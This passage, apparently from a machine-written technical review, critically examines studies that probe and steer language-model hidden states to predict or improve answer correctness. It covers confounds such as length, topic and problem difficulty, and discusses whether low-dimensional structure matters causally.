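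Length can have a similar effect, because wrong answers are often longer and longer answers have more principal components. Length also changes how straight the path appears. Gjølbye and colleagues measured directness, the distance between a trajectory's endpoints divided by the distance it travels. In reasoning models on programming problems, directness had a median correlation of −0.73 with difficulty, so the paths seemed less direct on harder problems. After they removed the effect of length, the correlation was +0.41. The size of this reversal depends on the correction formula, but it is a good reason to distrust comparisons of straightness between right and wrong answers that don't correct for length. Sun and colleagues' predictor did almost as well after they balanced the lengths of right and wrong solutions, so length doesn't explain the whole difference.

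A grader may mark correct answers wrong because they are worded unexpectedly, as probably happened with Li and colleagues' exact-match labels. The hidden states of the "wrong" group can then occupy a different region from those of the "right" group because of answer format, even if the reasoning was equally good.

Topic can also separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is good at algebra and bad at geometry, its right answers will mostly be about algebra, and hidden states carry a lot of information about the subject. The group that covers more subjects will probably also have the higher dimension. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) divides questions into categories with accuracies of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%. A probe on the hidden state predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline that used the prompt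 and the category. Within single categories, the differences were +3.0 and −2.5 points, both within the noise.

A difference in group size alone can produce a gap in estimated dimension between right and wrong answers. Neighbour-based estimates usually rise with the number of points, so the larger group tends to look higher-dimensional.

### A benchmark can look like a type of reasoning

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that a confounded difference can look convincing. They gave Qwen3 14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, using LogiQA 2.0 to represent deduction, ARC-Challenge induction, and αNLI abduction, which means choosing the best explanation. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The three types formed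 separate clusters with different curvatures, and their TwoNN dimensions were 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6.

The geometric analysis used only questions that the model answered correctly, so correctness can't explain the gap of 13 dimensions. But pooling the benchmarks could easily make right and wrong answers seem to differ in dimension, because most of the errors came from LogiQA. The model got 73.2% of the LogiQA questions right, compared with 93.6% for ARC-Challenge and 91.2% for αNLI. Even if each benchmark had the same dimension for right and wrong answers, averaging the three figures, weighted by each benchmark's share of the right or wrong answers, would give 28.1 for right answers and 24.5 for wrong ones.

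Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of format. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict each hidden state from its benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length. They subtracted this prediction from the hidden state and trained a new probe on the residual. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explains the whole separation.

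However, the method would have produced this fall almost regardless of what the hidden states represent. Every deductive question came from LogiQA and every LogiQA question was deductive, so the benchmark and the type of reasoning are the same label. Regressing out the benchmark amounts to subtracting each benchmark's average state, after which all three groups have an average of nearly zero. If $r_i$ is the residual for question $i$, the slope of the probe's loss for type $k$, with all weights at zero, is

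$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_i r_i - \sum_{i \text{ of type } k} r_i \approx 0$$

Logistic regression has no local minima to get stuck in, so weights near zero are the best fit, and its predictions are no better than chance. The same would happen if the language model represented deduction independently of format. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove real signal, and they leave a milder test for future work. That test would remove only the effects of the number of options and the response length.

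In the study by Sahoo and colleagues, a probe for the benchmark is just as accurate as the probe for reasoning type, and the results can't show which of the two the probe detects. Its perfect accuracy is therefore no evidence for separate types of reasoning. The study doesn't show that format is the only cause. The probe stayed nearly perfect when only the two benchmarks with four options were kept, so the number of options can't fully explain its accuracy. Vocabulary and subject seem more likely explanations.

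### What a final-answer label leaves out

Even with perfect grading, wrong answers include very different failures. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) separated them by having the model restart from different points in its own wrong solutions. They sampled 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of Qwen3 4B and 8B, mostly four per problem. They divided each wrong solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and, at about every second step, had the model write 8 or 16 new continuations. A solution counts as recoverable at a given point if more than 10% of the continuations from that point, or from any single later point, reach the right answer.

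They also trained a probe on final-answer labels. The last two columns of the table show how often this probe missed an error by giving the wrong solution at least a 50% chance of being right. The shares were calculated from the counts in the paper.

| Kind of failure | Share of errors, 4B | Share of errors, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never recoverable | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
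| Recoverable until one step | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable to the end | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates are not very surprising. At least 80% of the solutions are right, so a well-calibrated probe will often give a wrong solution a more than 50% chance of being right. The probe catches errors best when the model could still have corrected them. At 8B, the miss rate was still 12.5 points higher for solutions that became unrecoverable at a single step than for those that stayed recoverable to the end, after controlling for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start. At 4B, the difference was only 3.7 points.

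Given the same hidden states, a second probe, trained partly on how often the continuations succeeded, ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. But a correctness probe's score isn't a general measure of how badly the reasoning has gone wrong.

More than half of the wrong solutions come from problems that the model had almost no chance of solving. These problems contribute few right answers, so a pooled comparison of the geometry of right and wrong solutions is largely a comparison between problems the model can solve and problems it can't.

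Right answers are also a mixture, because a model sometimes reaches them through faulty reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues count a continuation as a success if its final answer is right, even if the argument is invalid. If a model properly solves 50 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will get about 12.5 more right by luck, so a fifth of its right answers will involve no sound reasoning. If activations had dimension 10 during sound reasoning and 15 during unsound reasoning, the right answers would average 11 and the wrong ones 15. Lucky answers therefore tend to make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one. Removing them requires someone to check the argument as well as the answer.

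Some of the probe's signal survives controls. Its AUC for the final answer was 0.81 at both model sizes and fell to 0.73 and 0.72 after Subhnil and colleagues removed the effects of length, difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. Without these controls, a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The hidden states therefore added fairly little to what the text of the solution already showed.

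### Comparing answers to the same question

Studying correctness has an advantage over studying type of reasoning because correctness can vary between answers to the same question. Subtracting the average hidden state of a question's answers removes what they share, including the question's difficulty and topic, but keeps the differences between right and wrong answers.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows why pooled results can't replace this comparison. An AUC is an average over pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so it splits into two parts:

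$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both answers are to the same question. A score that depends only on the question gives both answers in such a pair the same value, so its within-question AUC is exactly 0.5, whatever its overall AUC. If a study uses one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero, and a high AUC alone can't show that the hidden states contain any information about the attempt beyond what the question already provides.

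Sampling several answers per question doesn't control for differences between questions if the researcher still pools the answers. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99.05% of the right–wrong pairs came from different questions. One score based on the model's output probabilities had an AUC of 0.799 for pooled answers but 0.583 for answers to the same question. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) therefore reports a within-problem AUC alongside the pooled one where the distinction matters.

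Problem difficulty alone can predict whether an answer is right about as well as published probes do. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 was right from the model's success rate on its other solutions to the same problem. For 92% of the problems, that rate came from only one other solution. The predictor used no information from the solution itself, yet its AUC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut cites for published probes.

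To isolate correctness, a study of dimension would sample many answers to each question and keep only the questions that received both right and wrong answers. It would use the same number of tokens from every answer and equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question. It would then compute the difference in estimated dimension between the right and wrong answers to each question and average these differences over all questions. Finally, it would shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the answers to each question and repeat the calculation many times. If the effect is real, the original average should be larger than nearly all the averages from shuffled labels.

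The researcher should also choose the layer and the estimator's settings on one set of questions and test them on another. Subhnil and colleagues checked the effect of skipping this separation by splitting their data by solution instead of by problem, so that 97.6% of the validation solutions shared a problem with the training set. The overall AUC barely changed, but the difference between kinds of failure for the 4B model grew from 3.7 to 8.5 points.

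There are at least three ways to equalise the number of tokens, and each has a drawback. The first 500 tokens of a solution may end before the mistake. The last 500 may contain a final check in one answer and an unfinished attempt in another. Taking 500 tokens at equal intervals leaves larger gaps between them in a long answer than in a short one. It would be sensible to try all three and see whether the result depends on the choice.

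The design excludes questions that the model always or never solves, which removes most of the errors in the data of Subhnil and colleagues. It can therefore show what distinguishes a success from a failure only on questions that the model sometimes solves.

### Results from probes when the question is fixed

Several researchers have made such comparisons with probes. Bulut took a distilled DeepSeek model's public solutions to 128 MATH problems, 256 for each problem, and found 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested Ouro-RLTT, which passes every token through the same 48 layers four times, on logic puzzles and GSM8K. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues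 (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, studied models that write programs, which automatic tests can mark as right or wrong.

| Work | Hidden states used | AUC, pooled | AUC, same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulut | First 4 tokens, MATH | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Kirin | First 48 tokens, logic puzzles | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Kirin | First 96 tokens, GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Last token, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.96 | About 0.65 |
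| Miglani and colleagues | Whole program, Qwen2.5-Coder | Not given | 0.68 |

Bulut's result is the clearest case where the signal came from the question. Among solutions to the same question, the probe was at chance in telling right from wrong at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. A probe trained after subtracting each problem's average state did slightly better, reaching 0.556 at token 32. Most of the remaining signal came from three problems. In two of them, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model answered without reasoning. However, these tests covered only early tokens, when many solutions may not have gone wrong yet.

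Kirin's experiment with logic puzzles comes closest to the ideal design, because it uses the same number of tokens from each answer and tests on unseen questions. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, with a 95% interval of 64% to 83%. But the signal seems to come from how early an answer commits to a conclusion. Across all 237 available pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 76% of the time when the wrong answer committed first, and only 52% otherwise. A simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe. On GSM8K and on a second version of the model, the results were compatible with chance.

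Yuan and colleagues report a difference between right and wrong solutions of 0.55 standard deviations for Qwen2.5 3B, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed. The differences for three other models are 0.13, 0.63 and 0.69, although the paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the difference had the wrong sign and was not statistically significant. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions, so none of these figures is precise. The probe is also applied to the end of a finished solution, which already contains the answer.

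The results for programs are the best evidence that a difference between right and wrong answers survives controls. In six models that write a program by repeatedly revising all of it, a probe on the best layer had a within-problem AUC of about 0.67 to 0.82. These scores are somewhat inflated because Miglani and colleagues used them to choose the best layer. They also made tiny edits to programs, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and compared versions that passed the tests with versions that failed. In one model, the AUC was 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another, which length, topic and style can hardly explain. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the model's own probability for its program had an AUC of 0.70, slightly better than the probe's.

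Subhnil and colleagues came close to testing REMA's idea that errors move away from correct answers. For each wrong solution, they measured how far every step was from the steps of correct solutions to the same problem. If errors leave a region of correct reasoning, this distance should be unusually large at the step where the solution becomes unrecoverable. The distance identified that step with an AUC of only 0.55 or 0.56, while guessing that later steps are more likely gave 0.63 to 0.74. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the hidden states came from positions up to 512 tokens too early and the unrecoverable step was determined from a small number of continuations.

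### Nobody has run the test for dimension

These studies all test whether a score can rank right answers above wrong ones. None estimates the dimension of each group, right and wrong, among answers to the same question. *Student Guides Teacher* had suitable data, with 16 answers to each AIME problem, but it averaged the fall in effective rank over answers to different problems.

The test would now take fairly little work, because Gjølbye and colleagues have published the trajectories whose dimension they estimated. The archive is about 3 terabytes and covers five layers of each model. Most models have five answers per problem. If a model solves a problem half the time, five answers will include both right and wrong ones 94% of the time. If it solves the problem nine times out of ten, the chance falls to 41%, but it rises to 96% with 30 answers, which the archive has for one model.

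Comparing clouds of averaged answers, as REMA does, requires many more answers to each question. Bulut's 22 problems have 256 solutions each, of which about 99 are wrong on average, though the number varies from problem to problem. A TwoNN estimate of dimension from 100 points has a random error of about 10%, so a single problem could reveal only a large difference in dimension. Averaging over problems would reduce the error. Anyone with the model could recover the hidden states by running the public solutions through it.

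## Whether the model uses the low-dimensional structure

Hidden states can differ between right and wrong answers, even after every control, without that difference affecting how the model reaches them. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden states while the model is working and check how the output changes. Since 2025, several groups have found directions in the hidden states that affect how long a model reasons and, to a smaller extent, how often it is right. None has shown that correct reasoning depends on staying in a low-dimensional region.

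### What an intervention can show

Suppose two entries of a hidden state, $u$ and $v$, both equal 1 when the model is about to answer correctly and 0 otherwise, but later layers use only $u$. A probe on $v$ predicts correctness perfectly, yet changing $v$ has no effect on the answer. Hidden states probably contain a lot of information that, like $v$, predicts correctness but isn't used. For example, a hidden state could encode how familiar a question looks, which could predict correctness even if no later layer used it.

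The most common intervention is steering, which pushes the hidden state in a chosen direction during generation. If pushing states towards those of correct answers makes the model answer correctly more often, the direction affects the output. The model may still not rely on that direction in ordinary use, because steering can produce states that would never occur without it.

Removal tests whether the model needs a subspace by deleting the part of each hidden state that lies in it and letting the model continue. If accuracy stays the same, the model can do without the subspace. A drop in accuracy means the subspace held something the model needed, though not necessarily anything specific to correctness.

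Both tests need a comparison with random directions, since any large enough disturbance changes the output. Random pushes of equal length are a weak control, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given direction. A random push therefore barely moves the state along the few directions where states vary most, and a learned direction can have a larger effect simply because it is one of them. A stricter control would draw random directions with the same covariance as the hidden states, like the matched noise used as a baseline for dimension estimates.

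### Pushing states towards correct reasoning

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing whether returning to a region of correct reasoning repairs errors. From correct solutions to GSM8K training problems, they took the final-layer state before each "Step" marker, reduced it to 128 principal components and averaged the results for each step number. This gave a reference path $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ for the reduced states. On a new problem, they measured the distance at each step boundary,

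$$\delta_j = \lVert z_j - \mu_j \rVert$$

where $z_j$ is the current reduced state, and kept a running total. If either the distance or the total exceeded a threshold for that step, they pushed the state towards $\mu_j$ along the 32 largest components. One solution could receive several pushes.

Steering helped on problems with six or seven steps but had almost no effect on shorter ones. Sun and colleagues don't state how many problems were in each group, so the last two columns give the smallest counts that fit their percentages.

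| Steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Problems | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.44% | 83.04% | 171 | 129 to 142 |
| 7 | 67.69% | 75.38% | 65 | 44 to 49 |

At least 97% of the answers that were already right stayed right. Given the group sizes, this means steering corrected 13 to 16 of the six-step answers and made at most three wrong. That improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, though the net gain of five answers on seven-step problems could be. Together, the two gains total 18 answers, or 1.4% of the 1,319 test problems.

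Sun and colleagues report no comparison with random pushes, so the gain may not depend on the reference path. The path is also the same for every problem, so a push towards it can't supply a missing number or correct a particular mistake in the algebra.

The choice of layer is a more serious problem. The model uses the final layer's hidden state only to score the next token, and later tokens read the states from earlier layers. Sun and colleagues don't say where they apply the push, but they compute the path and the distance at the final layer. If they also push there, steering can change an answer only by changing the next token at a step boundary. For example, it could make the model start another step instead of giving its answer, but it couldn't return later computation to a region of correct reasoning.

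In a separate experiment, they changed the text instead of the hidden states, and the gain was similar. When their correctness predictor flagged a solution as likely to be wrong, they inserted "Step" just before the final answer so that the model kept working. This fixed 26 of the 90 flagged errors but spoiled 14 of the roughly 72 right answers that the predictor had flagged by mistake, for a net gain of 12. Inserting "Step" into every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and inserting "Wait, let me double check." lowered it by 30.5. Evidently the model can fix some errors by doing more work, but it is important to predict which solutions are wrong before intervening. The experiment doesn't test whether a low-dimensional region matters, because inserted text changes all the later hidden states in every direction.

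Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, pushed a base model (one without further training in reasoning) towards the dynamics of its reasoning-trained counterpart. They reduced the hidden state at the end of each sentence to a few dimensions, then fitted the same kind of switching model as Carson and Reisizadeh, with roughly three to six "latent policy states", each with its own linear rule. Every 20 tokens, they found the policy state nearest to the base model's current hidden state and pushed the model towards the transition that the reasoning model would most likely make next.

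They tested this only on problems that the base model had got wrong eight times out of eight. With steering, the model got at least one right answer in eight attempts on 22% to 60% of them, depending on the model and benchmark. The baseline is zero because of how they chose the problems, and they report no second set of unsteered attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight new attempts is

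$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

whatever happened in the first eight. This is 22% for $p = 0.03$ and 60% for $p = 0.11$. So trying again without any steering could produce the whole effect, if the model had a small chance of solving these problems all along.

The transplant probably has the same limitation as Sun and colleagues' steering. The pushes are at the last layer of each model, which is layer 31 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, counting from zero. If a push changes the layer's output, it affects only the choice of one token in every 20. That may well change the course of a solution, but so would replacing an occasional token at random.

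### Learned directions against random ones

Cho and colleagues compared steering along the weights of their correctness probe with steering along random directions. They added the probe direction to the hidden state at every token while the model answered questions from TruthfulQA. For Qwen2 7B, they did this at layer 20 of 28, so later layers could use the change. On 617 held-out questions, the error rate was 56% without steering, 52% with the strongest push towards correctness and 61% with the strongest push away from it. The two extremes differed by 9.1 percentage points before rounding, and the difference ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points in five other models.

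A random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and one orthogonal to the learned direction changed it by 0.3. These are nearly the same control, because the orthogonal direction is the random one with its component along the learned direction removed, and in 3,584 dimensions the two typically differ by about one degree. But the learned direction had a much larger effect than either, which is good evidence that it affects how often the model gives a wrong answer, at least for TruthfulQA's short factual questions.

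Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, steered chains of thought with a subspace of 32 directions. They ran models on pairs of texts that expressed the same logical argument in English and in symbols, averaged the hidden states for each version, and looked for directions along which the two versions had closely matching values. During generation, they changed the hidden state $h$ at one layer to

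$$\tilde h = h + \lambda \lVert h \rVert \frac{Ph}{\lVert Ph \rVert}$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda = 0.08$, the push is 8% as long as the hidden state. It amplifies whatever the state already contains in the subspace and doesn't aim at any particular location.

Steering raised accuracy in all 20 combinations of five models and four logic benchmarks, by an average of 4.3 percentage points (range 1.6 to 11.0). The smallest gains amount to eight questions out of 500, but chance would rarely produce gains in all 20 cases. Putting three worked examples in the prompt gave higher accuracy than steering in 11 of the 20 cases.

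Fang and colleagues plot a comparison with random directions for one case, Llama 3.1 8B on PrOntoQA, a benchmark of puzzles about invented creatures. Random directions gave no consistent gain in accuracy. Reversing the sign of $\lambda$, which weakens the part of the state in the subspace, sharply lowered accuracy. The subspace therefore seems to contain something the model uses on these puzzles.

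It is less clear that the subspace captures logic. The English and symbolic versions of a proof share the names of the creatures and their properties, and a method that looks for matching values will find those too. Tokens for names and concepts had the largest share of their hidden states in the subspace, while negations and words such as "every" had a smaller share. For one benchmark, both versions also ended with the same sentence stating the right answer.

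The share of the hidden state's squared length that lay in the subspace only weakly predicted whether an answer was right. Fang and colleagues averaged this share over each solution, and the AUC peaked at about 0.65. Right and wrong solutions therefore overlap heavily on this measure, even though amplifying the subspace improves accuracy.

### Removing and swapping subspaces

Cho and colleagues also removed their correctness direction from the hidden states of five models. A probe trained to detect correctness then performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.51. This supports their conclusion that the subspace is necessary for detection, but removing the information that a linear probe can detect is bound to make such a probe fail. They didn't measure whether the models themselves gave more wrong answers after the removal, so the result doesn't show that the models need the direction.

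The third method, distributed alignment search, learns a small subspace and swaps its contents between a correct and an incorrect example. If the predicted correctness also switches, the subspace contains the information the prediction depends on. Subspaces of one to five dimensions gave the best results in the five models tested.

Cho and colleagues accept that steering can show that one direction has an effect, but not how many dimensions are involved. They say removal has the same limitation, because deleting one direction is enough in theory to defeat a linear probe for a yes-or-no label. They base their claim of "at most five" causal dimensions on the swaps alone, and limit it to the five models and the layer they tested.

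Even that claim is probably too strong. In four of the five models, swapping 32 dimensions worked less well than swapping the best small number. But a 32-dimensional subspace can include the best five-dimensional one, so a perfect search should do at least as well with 32. The decline suggests the search had trouble fitting the larger subspace. The experiment shows that a few dimensions are enough to change the prediction, but it doesn't rule out others that could also change it. It also measured predicted correctness, scored by AUC, rather than changes in the text the model writes.

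Harrasse and colleagues also report a swap, but they made it in their switching model, not in the language model. After fitting the switching model, they shuffled which rule applied to which policy state, and it then predicted the next hidden state much less accurately. They call this a causal intervention and say that it tests whether the policy states are "functionally necessary". The drop in accuracy shows that the fitted rules differ from one another, but it can't show that the language model depends on the policy states, because the shuffle changed nothing in the language model.

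### Effects on the length of reasoning

Several of these interventions change how much the model writes, and some of the gains in accuracy may come from that. On PrOntoQA, Fang and colleagues found that steering shortened previously wrong solutions by an average of 9.8 lines and lengthened previously correct ones by 2.1. They counted an answer as wrong if the model hadn't finished within 1,024 new tokens. In their example, the unsteered model keeps repeating that it can't conclude anything, whereas the steered model gives a short argument and stops. Ending such loops is an improvement, and random pushes didn't raise accuracy as much, but the gain may have more to do with when the model stops than with whether its logic is sound.

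Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, set out to shorten reasoning. They subtracted the average hidden state for concise reasoning from the average for redundant reasoning to get a direction $r$ of length 1, and then partly removed it from every hidden state at every layer:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, r\,(r^\top h)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this deletes the whole component along $r$. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the number of tokens fell as $\alpha$ increased, then rose beyond 1.5, and some outputs degenerated into endless zeros. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimate of $r$. They found that ten principal components accounted for more than 70% of the variance in the states. They called the subspace spanned by these components a low-dimensional manifold and projected $r$ onto it. The table shows the results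 for DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, using the projected direction and $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Model | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2,035 to 593 | 76.7% to 77.2% | 11,352 to 10,134 | 26.7% to 30.0% |
| 7 billion | 1,143 to 440 | 87.5% to 87.6% | 10,784 to 8,457 | 50.0% to 53.3% |
| 8 billion | 1,217 to 542 | 82.7% to 82.8% | 11,278 to 9,457 | 33.3% to 50.0% |
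| 14 billion | 742 to 438 | 93.2% to 93.6% | 9,986 to 8,132 | 66.7% to 63.3% |

The method shortens answers by up to 71% and hardly changes accuracy on GSM8K. The only large gain in accuracy is on AIME, where the 8-billion-parameter model solves five more problems out of 30. Two other methods of shortening answers gained four problems on the same test, so this gain doesn't depend on the manifold.

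The direction may not represent overthinking specifically. Huang and colleagues took the redundant states at the word "wait", partway through long answers, and the concise states at the end of the prompt, so the two groups would differ even if overthinking had no representation of its own. States taken at the same word are also likely to be similar, which would reduce the number of components needed to describe them.

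Noise removal is also a doubtful explanation for why the projection helps. According to Huang and colleagues' formula, the error in $r$ is spread across directions in proportion to the variance of the states. Ten components with over 70% of the variance therefore also hold over 70% of the expected squared error, and projecting onto them removes less than 30%. A more likely reason is that a strong push along the discarded directions, where states normally vary little, disrupts the model. That would make the projection a good general technique for steering. In another model, it also improved a direction for suppressing refusals, which have little to do with reasoning.

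Sun and colleagues could lengthen reasoning as well as shorten it. They computed a direction from the average difference between the model's states before the answer marker and its states before earlier steps, then pushed the states against that direction to keep the model reasoning. Doing this in the middle layers on all GSM8K problems raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or about five more correct answers. The same direction raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%, a gain of nine problems. Much stronger pushes made the model repeat its steps without making progress.

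*Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that most steering methods can overshoot because they push in one fixed direction, when neither longer nor shorter reasoning is better in general. It proposes steering toward a target instead, and reports that efficient reasoning steps form a concentrated region in the hidden states. This finding is about efficiency, which doesn't guarantee correctness.

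### A direction that matters does not imply a region

The results support the claim that some directions affect the length of reasoning and some affect accuracy by a few percentage points. Neither these experiments nor better versions of them would be enough to support the claim that correct reasoning depends on staying in a low-dimensional region.

In the earlier example of a ball in 4,096 dimensions, only the sign of the first coordinate decides whether an answer is right. Pushing states along that coordinate raises accuracy, setting it to zero makes every answer wrong, and random pushes of the same length do almost nothing. These are the strongest results the three interventions could give, but the states that lead to right answers still fill half of the ball and so have 4,096 dimensions.

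If the model depends on a low-dimensional region, we should also find that moving a state off the region in any direction causes errors, while moving it the same distance along the region leaves the reasoning sound, though perhaps about a different problem. None of these experiments compares the two. The closest hypothesis is in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, which proposes that the outputs of certain attention heads leave a "low-dimensional correctness manifold" when the model makes an error. Unlike a fixed push, its correction depends on the trajectory's current position. But even if such a correction improves accuracy, it could work by moving states along one useful direction.

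Some evidence also suggests that models can reason correctly with different arrangements of the hidden states. Huang and colleagues changed the states at every layer and token, and the models solved about as many problems as before. Harrasse and colleagues found that the policy states of base and reasoning-trained models differed even on problems that both models solved. Both results count against a single narrow region where the states must lie in all correct reasoning, though neither rules out a region broad enough to contain the changed states or a separate region for each model.

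A better experiment could build on Gurnee and colleagues' swaps of character counts. It would take a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem that agree up to some step, and move the correct solution's activations at a middle layer. Some moves would leave the proposed region and others would stay within it, all of equal length relative to the normal variation in each direction. The model would plausibly depend on the region if leaving it caused many more errors than moving within it, and if returning the incorrect solution's activations to it fixed the solution more often than other moves of the same size.
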